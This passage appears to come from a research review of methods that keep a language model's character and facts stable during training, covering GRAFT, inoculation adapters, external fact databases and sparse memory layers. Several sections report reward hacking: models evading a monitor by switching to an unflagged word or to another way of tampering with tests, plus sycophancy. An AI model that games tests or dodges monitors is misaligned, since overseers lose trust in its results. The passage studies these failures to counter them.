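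These modules separate subjects such as virology and nuclear physics. Using them to separate personas is conjecture. Developers would have to label pretraining text by the character it expresses, and a villain's speech also contains ordinary facts and grammar. Removing a "villain" module might backfire, as removing an "evil" direction did in Aneja and colleagues' experiments.

### Removable parts for unwanted habits

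*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing after pretraining. The method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags answers that seem to exploit the reward. Flagged answers update only the adapter to be deleted, while other answers update both. The monitor never lowers the reward, so evading it doesn't increase the reward.

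In one of their toy experiments, as in the goblin episode at OpenAI, the reward favoured a verbal habit. A model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions and got a small bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but missed "indeed", so penalising flagged answers taught the model to use "indeed" all the time. Across six such tasks, GRAFT left less of the unwanted behaviour than any other method the researchers tried.

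They also trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test. The monitor could detect only one way of cheating. When that was penalised, the model switched to another and used it in about 26 per cent of its answers. With GRAFT, it cheated 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent before training, and still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles. But when only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked just as well and needed no new parts.

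Deleting an adapter can also remove useful skills, because unflagged answers train both adapters. In four variants of two coding tests that looked less like the training data, deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. If a model cheats on every question, it also produces no honest answers to learn from. Ward and colleagues did not measure general factual accuracy.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train the removable part in advance, as an adapter that learns only the unwanted trait. They then freeze this adapter and attach it while a second adapter learns the real task. The first adapter serves the same purpose as the vector in preventive steering, and only the second stays in the finished model.

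In one experiment, researchers trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and wanted it to learn the French without becoming misaligned. The basic version of the method reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and kept about as much of the French. It also left fewer harmless prompts that could bring the unwanted trait back. Such prompts were the main weakness of inoculation prompting. Across nine set-ups, though, versions that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually lost more of the wanted one, and the uncertainty was large. The study scored traits, including sycophancy, but not the accuracy of the answers.

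### Keeping facts outside the network

The opposite approach is to store facts outside the model's weights, so that training on manner can't overwrite them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, marked specific facts in the pretraining text and copied 54.6 million of them into a database. To state Napoleon's date of birth, for example, the model writes a query and the database returns the answer. The training loss excludes the returned facts, so training does little to make the model memorise them.

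The table compares the share of correct claims in short biographies with the share of factual statements completed correctly.

| Model | Correct claims in biographies | Statements completed |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Same size, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The biographies contained about as many claims with the database as without it, so the model did not improve by making fewer claims. Its scores on general language tests were also similar. An ordinary 355-million-parameter model given whole Wikipedia articles did worse than a database model on biographies but much better at completing statements, so the database is not always the better way to supply facts.

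In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written queries with the model's own activations, which allowed a much larger store of 2.2 billion items. Their 360-million-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If those chat models answered from memory, the comparison reflects the value of a database more than the quality of the models. Both database projects tested small pretrained models, which have no assistant personality, so neither could show whether a database helps keep one stable.

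A sparse memory keeps facts inside the network but in separate slots. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. When they taught it new facts, they changed only the slots with the highest scores on

share of current lookups × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

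where B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. If B is 1,000, a slot that every batch uses has a logarithm of 0 and stays fixed. One that only nine batches use has a logarithm of about 4.6, so training can change it with little risk to other knowledge.

After learning 1,000 trivia facts, a model with memory layers scored 11 per cent lower on a different set of factual questions. An ordinary model scored 89 per cent lower after full fine-tuning and 71 per cent lower after LoRA. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already pretrained models and also found little forgetting, so developers may not need to include the layers from the start.

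Protecting facts while changing a model's manner would mean freezing the memory and training the rest, which neither study tried. This might not work well in Lin and colleagues' model, because only one of its 22 layers has a memory. The other layers presumably hold many facts too, and training on warm or flattering replies would still change those layers.

### What stability costs in factuality

Learning to abstain is a change of character. In the TruthRL experiments, wrong answers fell mostly because the models declined more questions, and a design that froze their habits would have prevented that drop. A KL penalty has the same problem, since it penalizes a useful change as much as a harmful one of the same size.

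Narrower protection should harm factuality less. SafeMoE restrains routing only for harmful requests, so a model could probably still learn to abstain when asked for an obscure person's birthday. GRAFT could in principle send flattery to the adapter that will be deleted and let honest abstention change the other one. Both are guesses, and the second depends on a monitor that can distinguish tactful honesty from flattery.

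Separate memory has the opposite limitation, because a model can have the right fact available and still not state it. Suppose a database supplies the right answer 95 per cent of the time, but the model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion in 20 per cent of those cases. It then answers 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 per cent of such questions correctly. A perfect database would raise this to 80 per cent, while removing the sycophancy would raise it to 95 per cent.

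A database might make abstention easier, since a failed search is a clear sign that the model lacks a fact. Zhao and colleagues' system rejects matches below a set similarity. Feldman and colleagues' system, as they describe it, inserts the closest entry, which could be wrong if the right one is missing. The model would still need training to say "I don't know" when the search fails, and later fine-tuning could undo that training.

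Removable adapters come closest to guaranteeing a stable personality. If developers freeze the base model and put all later training into adapters, deleting the adapters restores the old personality exactly, along with the old model's gaps in knowledge and its tendency to guess.
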